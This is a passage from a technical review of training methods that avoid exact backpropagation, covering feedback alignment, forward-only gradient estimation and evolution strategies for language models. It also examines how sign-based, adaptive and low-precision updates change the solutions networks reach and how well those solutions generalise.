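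The overall figure was misleading partly because it averages the cosines of two blocks, and under each method one block gets almost no useful signal. Under feedback alignment, the last block's signal is almost exact, but the first block's is nearly at right angles to the gradient. Under direct feedback alignment, only the first block's signal has any alignment with the gradient.

The cosine can also become meaningless because the true gradient nearly vanishes. In the networks that Hao and colleagues trained, random feedback pushes each block to enlarge its output in the direction given by the error signal, and nothing limits the size. Layer normalisation then rescales the output to a standard size, so the larger the signal, the less any given change to it affects the loss. In a narrower network with four blocks, direct feedback alignment enlarged the hidden signal to a length of about 10⁸,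 while the true gradient at the last layer shrank to about 10⁻⁹. To avoid dividing by zero, the software treats any vector shorter than 10⁻⁸ as if it had that length. With a gradient of length 10⁻⁹, even a perfectly aligned signal would therefore have a measured cosine of only 0.1.

This growth also occurred when every batch had new random labels, so it does not require a learnable task. Without the final layer normalisation, the signal still grew, but the gradient remained large enough to measure.

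Penalising the size of each block's output separated the two problems. A weak penalty restored a measurable gradient, but the average cosine in the deeper blocks stayed at −0.02. A penalty a hundred times stronger raised the cosine to 0.15, but it somewhat reduced the network's capacity, since it also lowered backpropagation's accuracy by 5.3 points.

Even a valid cosine for the deeper blocks did not predict accuracy. Hao and colleagues also tested two methods that derive error signals from small auxiliary networks. State Bridge predicts the network's final hidden state, and Credit Bridge estimates a single value for the current hidden state. All four methods below used the stronger penalty. The last column gives the fall in test loss after one small step along the error signals.

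| Method | Test accuracy | Cosine in deeper blocks | Fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Bridge | 45.3% | 0.32 | 0.00193 |
| Feedback alignment | 36.9% | 0.42 | 0.00021 |
| Credit Bridge | 36.0% | 0.68 | 0.00043 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 36.0% | 0.15 | 0.00005 |

Credit Bridge had more than twice State Bridge's cosine but scored nine points lower. This may be partly because the fall in the loss depends on the length of the true gradient as well as on the cosine. At the last layer, this gradient was about ten times as long with State Bridge as with Credit Bridge. For steps of equal length, the loss should therefore fall about 4.6 times as much with State Bridge, and the measured ratio was 4.5. Among the other three methods, a higher cosine went with a larger fall in the loss, but their accuracies were almost the same.

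The audit leaves open the possibility that random feedback can train deep layers in some settings. In the narrower network with four blocks, feedback alignment reached 40.1%, compared with 34.9% for untrained blocks. The audit also used the same optimiser settings for every method, and the transformer results from 2020 show that random feedback can do much better with settings of its own. But random feedback also did worse than leaving the blocks untrained in a small vision transformer, where untrained blocks gave 57.0% accuracy, feedback alignment 16.3% and direct feedback alignment 25.6%.

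### What positive alignment shows

A positive cosine guarantees only that a short enough step lowers the training loss, and by the squared-cosine rule the decrease may be tiny. If only one layer's update has a positive cosine, the guarantee covers a step in that layer alone. A positive cosine at one point in training also does not show that many such steps will produce useful features. Refinetti and colleagues note that high alignment late in training does not help if the early updates went in the wrong direction, and that a poorly aligned method might still reach a good solution by a different path.

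To find out whether random feedback has trained the deeper layers, researchers need to compare the network with one whose deeper layers stay random. In a similar comparison, the language models of Filipovich and colleagues did clearly better than models in which only the top layer was trained. The comparison is informative only if backpropagation itself beats the network with untrained deeper layers. On one synthetic task in the audit, backpropagation scored 79.6%, while the network with untrained deeper layers scored 90.8%.

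Alignment is an even weaker guide to generalisation. In *Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment*, a fully connected network with tanh activations had alignment cosines of 0.79, 0.87 and 0.64 in its three hidden layers. It classified 86.6% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 46.5% of the test images correctly. With a variant of leaky ReLU instead of tanh, the cosines were 0.84, 0.72 and 0.22, and the network classified only 68.7% of the training images but 52.9% of the test images correctly.

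## Estimating the gradient from random perturbations

Feedback alignment still passes errors backwards through the network. Other methods use only forward passes, so they don't need to store every layer's output. They change the weights slightly at random, measure how the loss changes and use this to choose a step direction. Some of these methods also work when the score, such as the number of puzzles a model solves, has no useful gradient.

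### One random direction

The simplest method draws a direction z with one random entry per weight, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It measures the slope of the loss along z and steps in proportion to that slope. The gradient estimate is

g = (z · ∇L) z

Forward-mode differentiation computes the slope exactly during a single forward pass. The alternative is to compare the loss at two nearby points:

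z · ∇L ≈ [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε

Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient (3, 4), and for simplicity each entry of z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The direction (1, 1) has a slope of 7, so the estimate is (7, 7), and (−1, −1) gives the same estimate. The directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give (−1, 1). These estimates average to (3, 4), so the method is unbiased. The two possible estimates have cosines of 0.99 and 0.14 with the gradient. The cosine is never negative, because the method steps backwards along z whenever z points uphill.

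With N weights, z has a length of about √N, but its component along the gradient is typically about 1, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is typically about 1/√N. Averaging the estimates from M directions raises the cosine to about √(M/(N + M)). For a network with a million weights, this is 0.001 with one direction, 0.01 with a hundred and 0.7 with a million. Each direction needs at least one forward pass, so an accurate estimate takes far more computation than backpropagation.

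### Guesses shaped by the network

Singhal and colleagues found much better directions by using information about the gradient from the forward pass. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about a million weights, but their gradient on a single example is the product of the layer's inputs, which are known, and an error signal with only 1,024 entries. Only the error signal has to be guessed. Its entries are zero for ReLU neurons that output zero, which typically leaves about half of them to guess at the start of training.

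The true signal also comes back through the next layer's weights, so Singhal and colleagues drew a random vector at the next layer and passed it back through those weights. A few strong directions often dominate the weights, which narrows the guess further. Singhal and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the next layer's inputs as guesses. SGD builds that layer's weights partly out of such inputs, so the signal passed back through the weights tends to resemble a mixture of them.

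They trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation and compared each kind of guess with the true gradient during training. The last column gives the fall in the loss after one step, as a fraction of the fall with backpropagation.

| Guess | Average cosine | Squared cosine | Progress in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction for all weights | 0.0003 | 0.00000009 | 0.000001 |
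| Random signal for each neuron | 0.016 | 0.00026 | 0.00069 |
| Random mixture of the next layer's inputs | 0.025 | 0.00063 | 0.0034 |
| Random signal passed back through the next layer's weights | 0.030 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 |

The first cosine is about 1/√N, where N is the network's roughly seven million weights. Progress was between 2 and 11 times what the squared-cosine rule guarantees, probably because the loss curves less along these updates than in the steepest direction. The figures are rough because progress varied a lot between batches and Singhal and colleagues tried only five step sizes. Still, the guesses shaped by the weights made about 1,700 times as much progress as purely random ones.

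### Bias at a fixed cosine

Narrowing the guesses biases the estimate. If the guesses vary twice as widely along one axis as along the other, a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (4, 1) on average, because each guess enters the estimate twice. Averaging more guesses does not remove the bias. When Singhal and colleagues averaged guesses shaped by the weights, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient stopped improving after about 1,000 guesses. It kept rising when they used an independent random signal for each neuron, which gives an unbiased estimate.

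To separate the effect of bias from that of cosine similarity, the researchers rotated random guesses towards the true gradient until their cosine similarity with it was 0.03, the same as for the biased guesses, which were shaped by the weights. This method needs the true gradient, so it is useful only as a test. The network then reached high training accuracy on CIFAR-10, much faster than with the biased guesses. A cosine similarity of 0.03 is therefore enough to fit this dataset if the errors average out.

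The difference almost disappeared without momentum. A likely reason is that momentum averages successive updates, which reduces independent noise but not a shared bias.

A biased gradient estimate can still train a network better if it is less noisy. In *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025) kept only the k strongest directions of the next layer's weights and gave them equal strength. In a small network, training accuracy after 300 epochs was 32.4% with k = 10, against 31.1% when they kept all the directions and 27.5% with k = 1. About ten directions contained most of the true gradient, so dropping the rest removed noise and added little bias. These networks were still far from fitting their training data.

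Close alignment with the true gradient did not ensure good generalisation. In one variant, Singhal and colleagues gave the last layer its exact error and drew the other guesses from a uniform distribution. The cosine rose as high as 0.6 during training, but the network classified only 33% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with over 95% of the training images. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which guesses along a few strong directions lower the rank of the weights, which makes the next gradients easier to guess.

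The opposite happened with LocalMixer, an architecture from earlier work on such methods. In the longest runs, training with guesses shaped by the weights gave a lower training accuracy than backpropagation but nearly the same test accuracy (77.4% compared with 77.6%).

### Fine-tuning with two forward passes

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with up to 66 billion parameters using random directions, even though by the squared-cosine rule a random direction should make almost no progress in a model with billions of weights. Their method, MeZO, picks one random direction per step and measures the slope along it with two forward passes. It stores only a random seed and regenerates the direction when needed, so training takes no more memory than running the model.

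"Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" compared MeZO with Adam on a 13-billion-parameter model and eleven language tasks, with 1,000 training examples each. On seven tasks, the best of three versions of MeZO came within a percentage point of Adam or beat it. Adam's largest lead was 14 points. MeZO used a twelfth of the memory but took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for Adam.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, each MeZO step was almost eight times as fast and needed an eighth of the processors, so fine-tuning took half as many GPU-hours. Malladi and colleagues stress that this saving depends heavily on the software. *FZOO* (2025) describes a variant that needs, on average, a third as many forward passes as MeZO because it adapts the step size to how much the losses vary between perturbations.

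The explanation Malladi and colleagues offer is that most directions are almost flat. The average curvature along a random direction is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues divided by N. Let β be the largest eigenvalue and write the sum as rβ. The number r is the effective rank, roughly the number of steep directions. The curvature along a random update is then about rβ/N instead of β. With a cosine of 1/√N, the fall in the loss from the best step in the descent lemma becomes about

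(‖∇L‖² / N) / (2rβ / N) = ‖∇L‖² / (2rβ)

The number of weights cancels out, and a random step makes about 1/r as much progress as the lemma guarantees for an exact one. Suppose a model has a billion weights, with a curvature of 10 in 100 directions and no curvature in the rest. Then r is 100, so the random step makes about 1% as much progress, rather than a billionth. Almost all of its error moves the weights along flat directions, which doesn't increase the loss.

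Nobody has measured the effective rank of such large models directly, because it would take too much computation. Malladi and colleagues rely on measurements in smaller networks and on earlier work that fine-tuned language models within a subspace of fewer than 200 dimensions. In their own experiments, training only a small set of added weights was not much faster than training all the model's weights, as expected if the speed depends on r rather than N.

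The theory also assumes that pretraining has already prepared the model for the task. MeZO worked only when the task included a prompt, which makes the task more like the text prediction the model learned in pretraining.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies test many perturbed copies of a model before each update. The training program draws M random perturbations εᵢ, scores the model with weights w + σεᵢ for each of them, and converts the scores to standardised values Zᵢ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The update is

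w → w + (α/M) (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_M ε_M)

For small σ, the scores differ mainly because of the slope along each perturbation, so this is close to averaging M random-direction estimates. The method needs only a score for each model's finished answers, so it is an alternative to reinforcement learning, which samples different answers from one model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Earlier work with much smaller networks used populations of 10,000 or more. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, needed a population of only 30 to fine-tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. The table compares the results with those of two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, with the same number of training examples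 evaluated for each method.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution strategies settings for every model but tuned the other two methods for each one. They also rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the penalty for departing from the original model was strong enough. This did not happen with evolution strategies, even without a penalty. Both tasks are narrow. Later work, such as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), extends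 the comparison to mathematical reasoning and the variety of solutions a model finds.

### When every perturbed model is worse

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) reported that evolution strategies can keep improving the current model, the parent, even when all the perturbed models score below it. They saw this when fine-tuning 7-billion-parameter models on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles with a population of 30. Early in training some perturbed models beat the parent, but later almost none did.

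Once the parent is good, most large perturbations damage it. In a space with billions of dimensions, all random perturbations have nearly the same length, so the damage from curvature is similar for each. Subtracting the average score removes this shared damage. If the parent scores 60% and three perturbed models score 50%, 52% and 54%, their standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update moves away from the first perturbation and towards the third, although both made the model worse.

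The update is also much shorter than the perturbations, because independent perturbations largely cancel when added. With Dailey and colleagues' settings (σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and M = 30), it is about 11 times shorter. The damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is only about 1/120 as large for the update as for a typical perturbed model.

The update is still almost entirely noise. In a model with 7 billion weights, the part of the update at right angles to the gradient is about 15,000 times as long as the part along it, so the cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is below 0.0001. Increasing the population size M shortens the noise in proportion to 1/√M but leaves the part along the gradient unchanged. In the Sudoku runs, the gain per update levelled off at a population of about 30, as the theory predicts once the noise is too short for curvature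 to matter.

Smaller perturbations produced more models that beat the parent, but training made less progress. The number of solved puzzles changes erratically between nearby weights, which hides the slope when perturbations are small. Very large perturbations fail too, because differences in curvature then outweigh the slope. Moving a short distance towards only the best of the 30 models also worked, but less well than the weighted sum.

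### Low-rank perturbations

Testing thousands of perturbed models is slow if each needs its own full set of random numbers. EGGROLL, which Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, perturbs each weight matrix W by a product of two thin random matrices. In the simplest case these are single columns a and b, and the perturbed layer computes

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b · x)

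For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a and b together contain 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All the perturbed models share W, so a processor can multiply by it efficiently for many of them at once, then add a correction for each that takes little computation. For billion-parameter models with large populations, this made training over a hundred times faster.

Each perturbation has rank one, but the update sums many of them, so it can have full rank. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that rank-one perturbations increase the variance of the estimate by only 0.098% for a matrix of this size, if the loss is nearly linear over the perturbation. Rank-one perturbations can also bias the estimate, though not for quadratic losses. For one specially constructed function, the bias makes the average update move away from the optimum.

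Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter recurrent language model on Countdown. With the same processor and training time, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could generate only 64, so more efficient use of the hardware probably explains part of the difference. With Qwen transformers, the two methods performed similarly.

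The released version of EGGROLL tests every perturbation in both directions, which doubles the number of evaluations. Kaya and Hashemi made it more efficient by instead comparing each perturbed model with the average of the others. At equal training time, their change raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 14.1 percentage points.

### Training from scratch

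The argument from effective rank assumes that pretraining has prepared the model for the task, and small populations have worked mainly in fine-tuning. In one exception, Dailey and colleagues used a population of 16 to train a network with 60,000 weights on MNIST, starting from random weights. Pretraining a language model this way has so far been much harder.

The squared error of an estimate from M directions is about N/M times the squared length of the gradient. To keep this ratio constant as the model grows, M must increase in proportion to N. Each forward pass also takes longer in proportion to N, so the computation per update grows with N². Using more directions per update also means fewer updates in the same training time. In *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) trained recurrent language models with 8.4 million parameters for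 about 150 GPU-hours each. The test loss was 2.00 with 64 directions per update, 2.11 with 256 and 2.00 with 1,024. Their reproduction of EGGROLL reached 2.21.

Splitting the model into two halves lowered the loss to 1.76. Each half learned from its own part of the data with its own loss, and the model averaged their predictions. If the parts of a model share one loss, perturbations to one part add noise to the estimate for the others. In a test with four parts, separate losses cut the squared error fourfold and lowered the test loss by 0.035 after 1,000 updates. The benefit was much smaller late in training, and the parts cannot learn a shared representation of all the text.

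Sarkar and colleagues used much larger populations to pretrain a small recurrent language model whose weights are 8-bit integers. With a population of 1,048,576, the model's test loss was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation with plain SGD. Both used the same number of text sequences per update, but the architectures differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. A population of two, comparable to MeZO's two evaluations per step, did much worse. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation.

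## How inexact updates change the solution selected

An inexact update can fit the training data and still lead to a different solution from the one exact gradients would reach. The regression example with inputs (3, 1) and target 10 shows how. From (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (3, 1), the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Suppose each update instead keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, so both weights always change by the same amount. The update then points along (1, 1), and its alignment with the gradient is

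(3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √2) ≈ 0.894

The squared cosine is 0.8, so the best step in this direction guarantees 80% of the decrease of an exact gradient step. Sign updates also fit the example exactly, but at (2.5, 2.5), where the largest weight is smaller than in any other exact fit.

The rule that produced the target determines which solution predicts better. The table shows the average squared error under two rules that both give 10 for the training example. The error is measured on new inputs that are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1.

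| True rule | Error of (3, 1) | Error of (2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 10 | 22.5 |
| 2x₁ + 4x₂ | 10 | 2.5 |

Both rules produce the same updates, the same alignment with the true gradient and the same training loss. High alignment can therefore ensure that the model fits the training data without determining how well the solution generalises.

### Adaptive methods on a constructed problem

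Adam and two related methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp, divide each entry of the gradient by a running measure of its size. If the entries keep the same proportions throughout training, as in this example, the results differ only in sign. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that if some multiple of sign(Xᵀy) fits every training example, all three methods converge to it from zero weights. X is the table of training inputs and y is the list of targets. In this example, the solution is (2.5, 2.5).

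Wilson and colleagues used the lemma to construct a classification problem, with labels of 1 and −1, on which adaptive methods fail. The first feature of every example equals its label, and the second and third are always 1. Each training example also has private features, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Positive examples have one private feature and negative examples have five. Only the first feature helps classify new examples.

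Suppose there are 60 positive and 40 negative training examples. The total gradient for the first feature is 100 times as large as for a private feature, but adaptive methods change both weights equally fast. They end with a weight of ¼ on each of the first three features and ¼ or −¼ on every private one. These weights fit all the training examples. But on a new negative example, the first three features contribute −¼ + ¼ + ¼ = ¼, so the classifier labels it positive, as it does every new example. Gradient descent instead puts a weight of about 0.97 on the first feature and 0.01 on each of the next two, and classifies every new example correctly.

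### What tuning changed

Wilson and colleagues also compared the methods on four practical tasks. On CIFAR-10, the best test error was 7.65% with SGD and 9.60% with RMSProp, the best adaptive method. SGD also had the lower training error by the end of training, so the gap in test error is not purely a difference in generalisation. The evidence is clearer for a language model that analysed the grammar of sentences, where Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst perplexity on held-out sentences.

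They had tuned the initial learning rate and its schedule but left the other settings at their defaults. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) reproduced the CIFAR-10 gap by searching only over the initial learning rate. When the search also covered momentum and Adam's stability constant ε, all four optimisers had nearly the same test error. A wider search over learning-rate schedules also closed the gap. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) points out that such replications are existence proofs. They refute the claim that SGD always wins on this task, but they do not show how often it wins across reasonable settings.

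Tuning ε can also make Adam behave like SGD with momentum. Adam adds this constant to each entry's divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If ε is much larger than the gradients, Adam divides every entry by almost the same number, and in the (3, 1) example it would end at (3, 1). If raising ε closes the gap, the reason may therefore be that Adam no longer departs from the gradient, not that the departure is harmless. The result from tuning only the schedule does not have this problem.

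### The margins that Adam and Muon favour

In classification, different optimisers can favour different kinds of margin. Gradient descent on separable data approaches the classifier with the largest margin for weights of a given Euclidean norm. Other methods measure the weights' size differently. For linear classifiers, idealised Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight. Muon makes the singular values of each update roughly equal, much as sign updates change every weight by the same amount. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves that an idealised version, which makes the singular values exactly equal, maximises the margin relative to the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

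Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended both results to deep networks with smooth activation functions, such as the square of ReLU. They assume infinitely small steps, a learning rate that decays fast enough and weights whose direction converges to one that classifies every training example correctly. That direction then satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the kind of margin associated with the optimiser. As with gradient descent, meeting these conditions does not guarantee the largest margin. For ordinary ReLU networks they need a further assumption, which their MNIST experiments appear to violate.

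In those experiments, two-layer networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Gradient descent, Muon and the sign-based methods (including Adam) each did best on the margin that the theory predicts for it. The experiments mainly compared margins rather than test accuracy.

Muon as people actually use it can have a different preference. It first divides the gradient matrix G by ‖G‖ + ε, where ‖G‖ is the Euclidean norm of the matrix's entries and ε is usually 10⁻⁷. It then applies a polynomial to the singular values five times, which brings them roughly to 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, examined what happens as the classifier fits its data and G shrinks towards zero. Eventually ‖G‖ + ε is almost equal to ε, and for very small inputs the polynomial just multiplies by a constant. The update then becomes approximately

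(a/ε) G

where a is the constant from the five applications. This is ordinary gradient descent with a rescaled learning rate. Wu and colleagues proved that practical Muon therefore reaches the same maximum-margin classifier as gradient descent, if the learning rate is small enough. The result covers full-batch linear classification, with or without momentum.

A single training example, a two-by-two matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, illustrates the difference. Gradient descent makes the first diagonal weight twice the second, and idealised Muon makes them equal. When Muon instead applies the standard polynomial five times, with ε set to zero, the first weight is only between 5/9 and 3/4 of the second. This solution maximises neither the gradient descent margin nor the idealised Muon margin, even though the updates approximate those of idealised Muon.

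Ordinary training may stay far from the limit in the theorem. The five applications multiply a tiny singular value by about 3.44⁵, or 485. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the approximation therefore becomes accurate only when the norm of G is well below 10⁻⁹, and language-model training normally stops long before the norm gets that small. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to stochastic training and nonlinear networks.

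The same issue affects the theory of Adam. Gronich and Vardi leave out Adam's stability constant because it is usually negligible in practice, but they cite an earlier analysis that kept the constant and found a preference for the Euclidean margin.

These theorems identify which solutions an optimiser favours, but they don't show that favouring them improves predictions. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should design optimisers partly for the properties of the solutions they reach, and not judge them only by speed.

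### Storing the error for the next step

Sign updates can also compress gradients when several machines train a network together, since each entry takes only one bit to send. But discarding the entries' sizes makes the update biased. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a gradient estimate is 4 with probability ¼ and −1 with probability ¾. Its average is ¼, but the average of its signs is −½, so sign updates go uphill on average.

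Sign updates can fail without sampling noise too. On the loss

½|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|

sign updates that start from (1, 1) only ever move along (1, −1) or the opposite direction. The sum x₁ + x₂ stays at 2, so the loss never falls below its starting value of 1.

Error feedback corrects this by storing whatever each compressed update leaves out and adding it to the next one. In Karimireddy and colleagues' version, the compressed update keeps each entry's sign and replaces its size with the average absolute value of all the entries. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first gradient step in the (3, 1) example is (1.5, 0.5). The method applies (1, 1) instead and stores the remainder, (0.5, −0.5). The next gradient step is (0.9, 0.3). Adding the remainder gives (1.4, −0.2), which compresses to (0.8, −0.8). The weights move from (1, 1) to (1.8, 0.2), then to (2.84, 1.24) and (3.07, 1.01). They converge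 to (3, 1), the solution gradient descent finds.

This works because the weights differ from a sum of exact gradient steps only by the stored error. If the weights start at zero, their distance from the span of the gradients is at most the length of that error. In linear regression, they then converge to the minimum-norm solution if the stored error vanishes as training reaches an exact fit. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error that is proportional to the learning rate.

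They tested the methods on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer residual network. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three runs. The two methods without momentum scale the signs by the average size of the entries.

| Batch size | SGD with momentum | Signs only | Signs with momentum | Signs with error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 75.35% | 73.14% | 72.20% | 74.43% |
| 32 | 76.22% | 73.18% | 72.65% | 75.43% |
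| 8 | 74.91% | 38.56% | 68.31% | 74.27% |

Error feedback recovered most of the lost accuracy, but not all of that loss was a failure to generalise. With batches of 8, training without error feedback was unstable and fitted even the training images poorly. Error feedback fitted the training data better than SGD at every batch size, yet its test accuracy was 0.6 to 0.9 points lower, so a small gap in generalisation remained. Karimireddy and colleagues tuned the learning rates only for batches of 128 and scaled them down for smaller batches. They ran all the experiments on a single machine, so the results do not cover training across several machines.

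### Updates lost to rounding

Low-precision training can introduce the same kind of bias. Suppose a computer stores a weight in multiples of 0.01 and each update should raise it by 0.002. Rounding to the nearest multiple discards every update, so the weight never moves. Rounding up with probability 0.2 gives the right average change but adds noise. Error feedback would store the lost 0.002 and add it to the next update. After three updates, the accumulated 0.006 would round up to 0.01, leaving −0.004 to add to the fourth.

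A good test loss at low precision does not by itself show whether rounding changed how well the model generalises. For example, Sarkar and colleagues' 8-bit language model differed in more than precision from the transformer they compared it with, so its held-out loss does not isolate the effect of rounding. That would require comparing low-precision and high-precision versions of the same model at equal training loss.

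### Which components random feedback learns first

Random feedback can also change the solution. In the earlier network with one hidden neuron, feedback alignment with b = 1 ended with two positive weights. From the same start, gradient descent with very small steps would end near w = −1 and v = −1. Both networks multiply their input by 1, so they make the same predictions.

In larger networks, the order of learning can affect predictions, especially if training stops early. Gradient descent from small weights learns the strongest components of a matrix first, and the weakest ones often consist mostly of noise. Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2021), in *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks*, studied whether feedback alignment does the same. With suitably aligned starting weights, a two-layer linear network splits into independent copies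 of the one-neuron network. Each copy has to make the product vw equal to one singular value λ of the target. With very small steps and a positive feedback weight b, its weights follow

dw/dt = b(λ − vw)

dv/dt = w(λ − vw)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dv/dw = w/b, so throughout training

v = w²/(2b) + K

The starting weights determine the constant K. If K is zero, as it is when both weights start at zero, the error in each component eventually shrinks at a rate proportional to λ^(2/3). A component of strength 1 then converges about 4.6 times as fast as one of strength 0.1, so the stronger component converges first, as in gradient descent.

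When K is negative, feedback alignment can learn the weak component before the strong one. If b = 1 and both components start at w = −2 and v = 0, then K = −2 and the output is zero. Gradient descent brings the strong component within 1% of its target by time 1.07 and the weak one by 1.15. Feedback alignment takes until 1.79 for the strong component and 1.19 for the weak one. As v becomes negative, the true gradient would push w further below zero, but random feedback pushes it up. This undoes part of the progress, and the strong component loses more because its weights have further to move.

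Girotti and colleagues prove that the order reverses for a more extreme start. If each copy begins very close to an unstable solution, the weights of weak components jump to their final values before those of strong ones. But vw already equals λ at the unstable solution, so every component starts almost perfectly fitted, loses the fit and then regains it. They acknowledge that random starting weights are unlikely to produce this case. Their remedy is to draw w at random and set v to w²/(2b), which makes K zero. Starting both weights very close to zero has nearly the same effect.

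Robertson and Koyejo (2024), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, found a similar constant in nonlinear networks. For a hidden neuron, let a be the list of incoming weights, c the outgoing weights and b the corresponding feedback weights. In ReLU networks trained with very small steps,

c · b − ½‖a‖²

does not change. If a neuron's incoming weights grow, its outgoing weights therefore have to align more with the feedback weights. If the incoming weights start near zero and c · b starts positive, c · b can hardly fall during training. Gradient descent has a different constant, ‖c‖² − ‖a‖², so the two methods generally follow different paths to different weights.

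Robertson and Koyejo also proved that the training loss falls to zero exponentially if the dot product of the update and the true gradient stays above a fixed multiple of the loss. This condition guarantees a fit to the training data but does not bound the error on new data.

### Solution coverage after evolution strategies

Two language models can be equally accurate on their first attempt but differ in how many problems they solve in several attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every k. Another model that solves each problem with probability 0.3 has a pass@1 of 30%, but its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

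*Beyond the Best Guess* compares this coverage after evolution strategies and after reinforcement learning (GRPO). The researchers trained six Qwen models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K with each method. GRPO usually had the higher pass@1, the two methods were about level at k = 2, and evolution strategies did better with more samples. For the Qwen 2.5 models, the original model overtook the one trained with GRPO when k was large enough, but it never overtook the one trained with evolution strategies.

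The researchers also trained larger models on harder mathematics problems and compared them with publicly available models that others had trained with reinforcement learning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they counted the problems that only the trained model got right (gained) and those that only the original model got right (lost).

| Test set | Gained, evolution strategies | Gained, reinforcement learning | Lost, evolution strategies | Lost, reinforcement learning |
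|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

Across the three sets, evolution strategies lost 24 problems and reinforcement learning lost 106. On more than a quarter of those 106, the model trained with reinforcement learning gave almost the same wrong answer every time. When the researchers chose the most common answer from a growing number of samples, evolution strategies again overtook reinforcement learning, so their advantage does not depend on being able to recognise a correct answer among many.

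Evolution strategies may preserve coverage because they maximise the average score of many perturbed models, which favours weights that still work after small changes. Reinforcement learning instead directly raises the probability of high-scoring answers, which can crowd out other correct answers.

The experiments do not isolate this mechanism, because evolution strategies and GRPO differed in what they rewarded as well as in how they estimated the update. In the GSM8K runs, evolution strategies scored one answer per problem, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, while GRPO sampled eight answers at random. GRPO also ran without a penalty for departing from the original model, which is a standard way to limit the loss of coverage. A comparison that used the same sampling for both methods, with and without the penalty, would show how much of the difference comes from the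 random perturbations.
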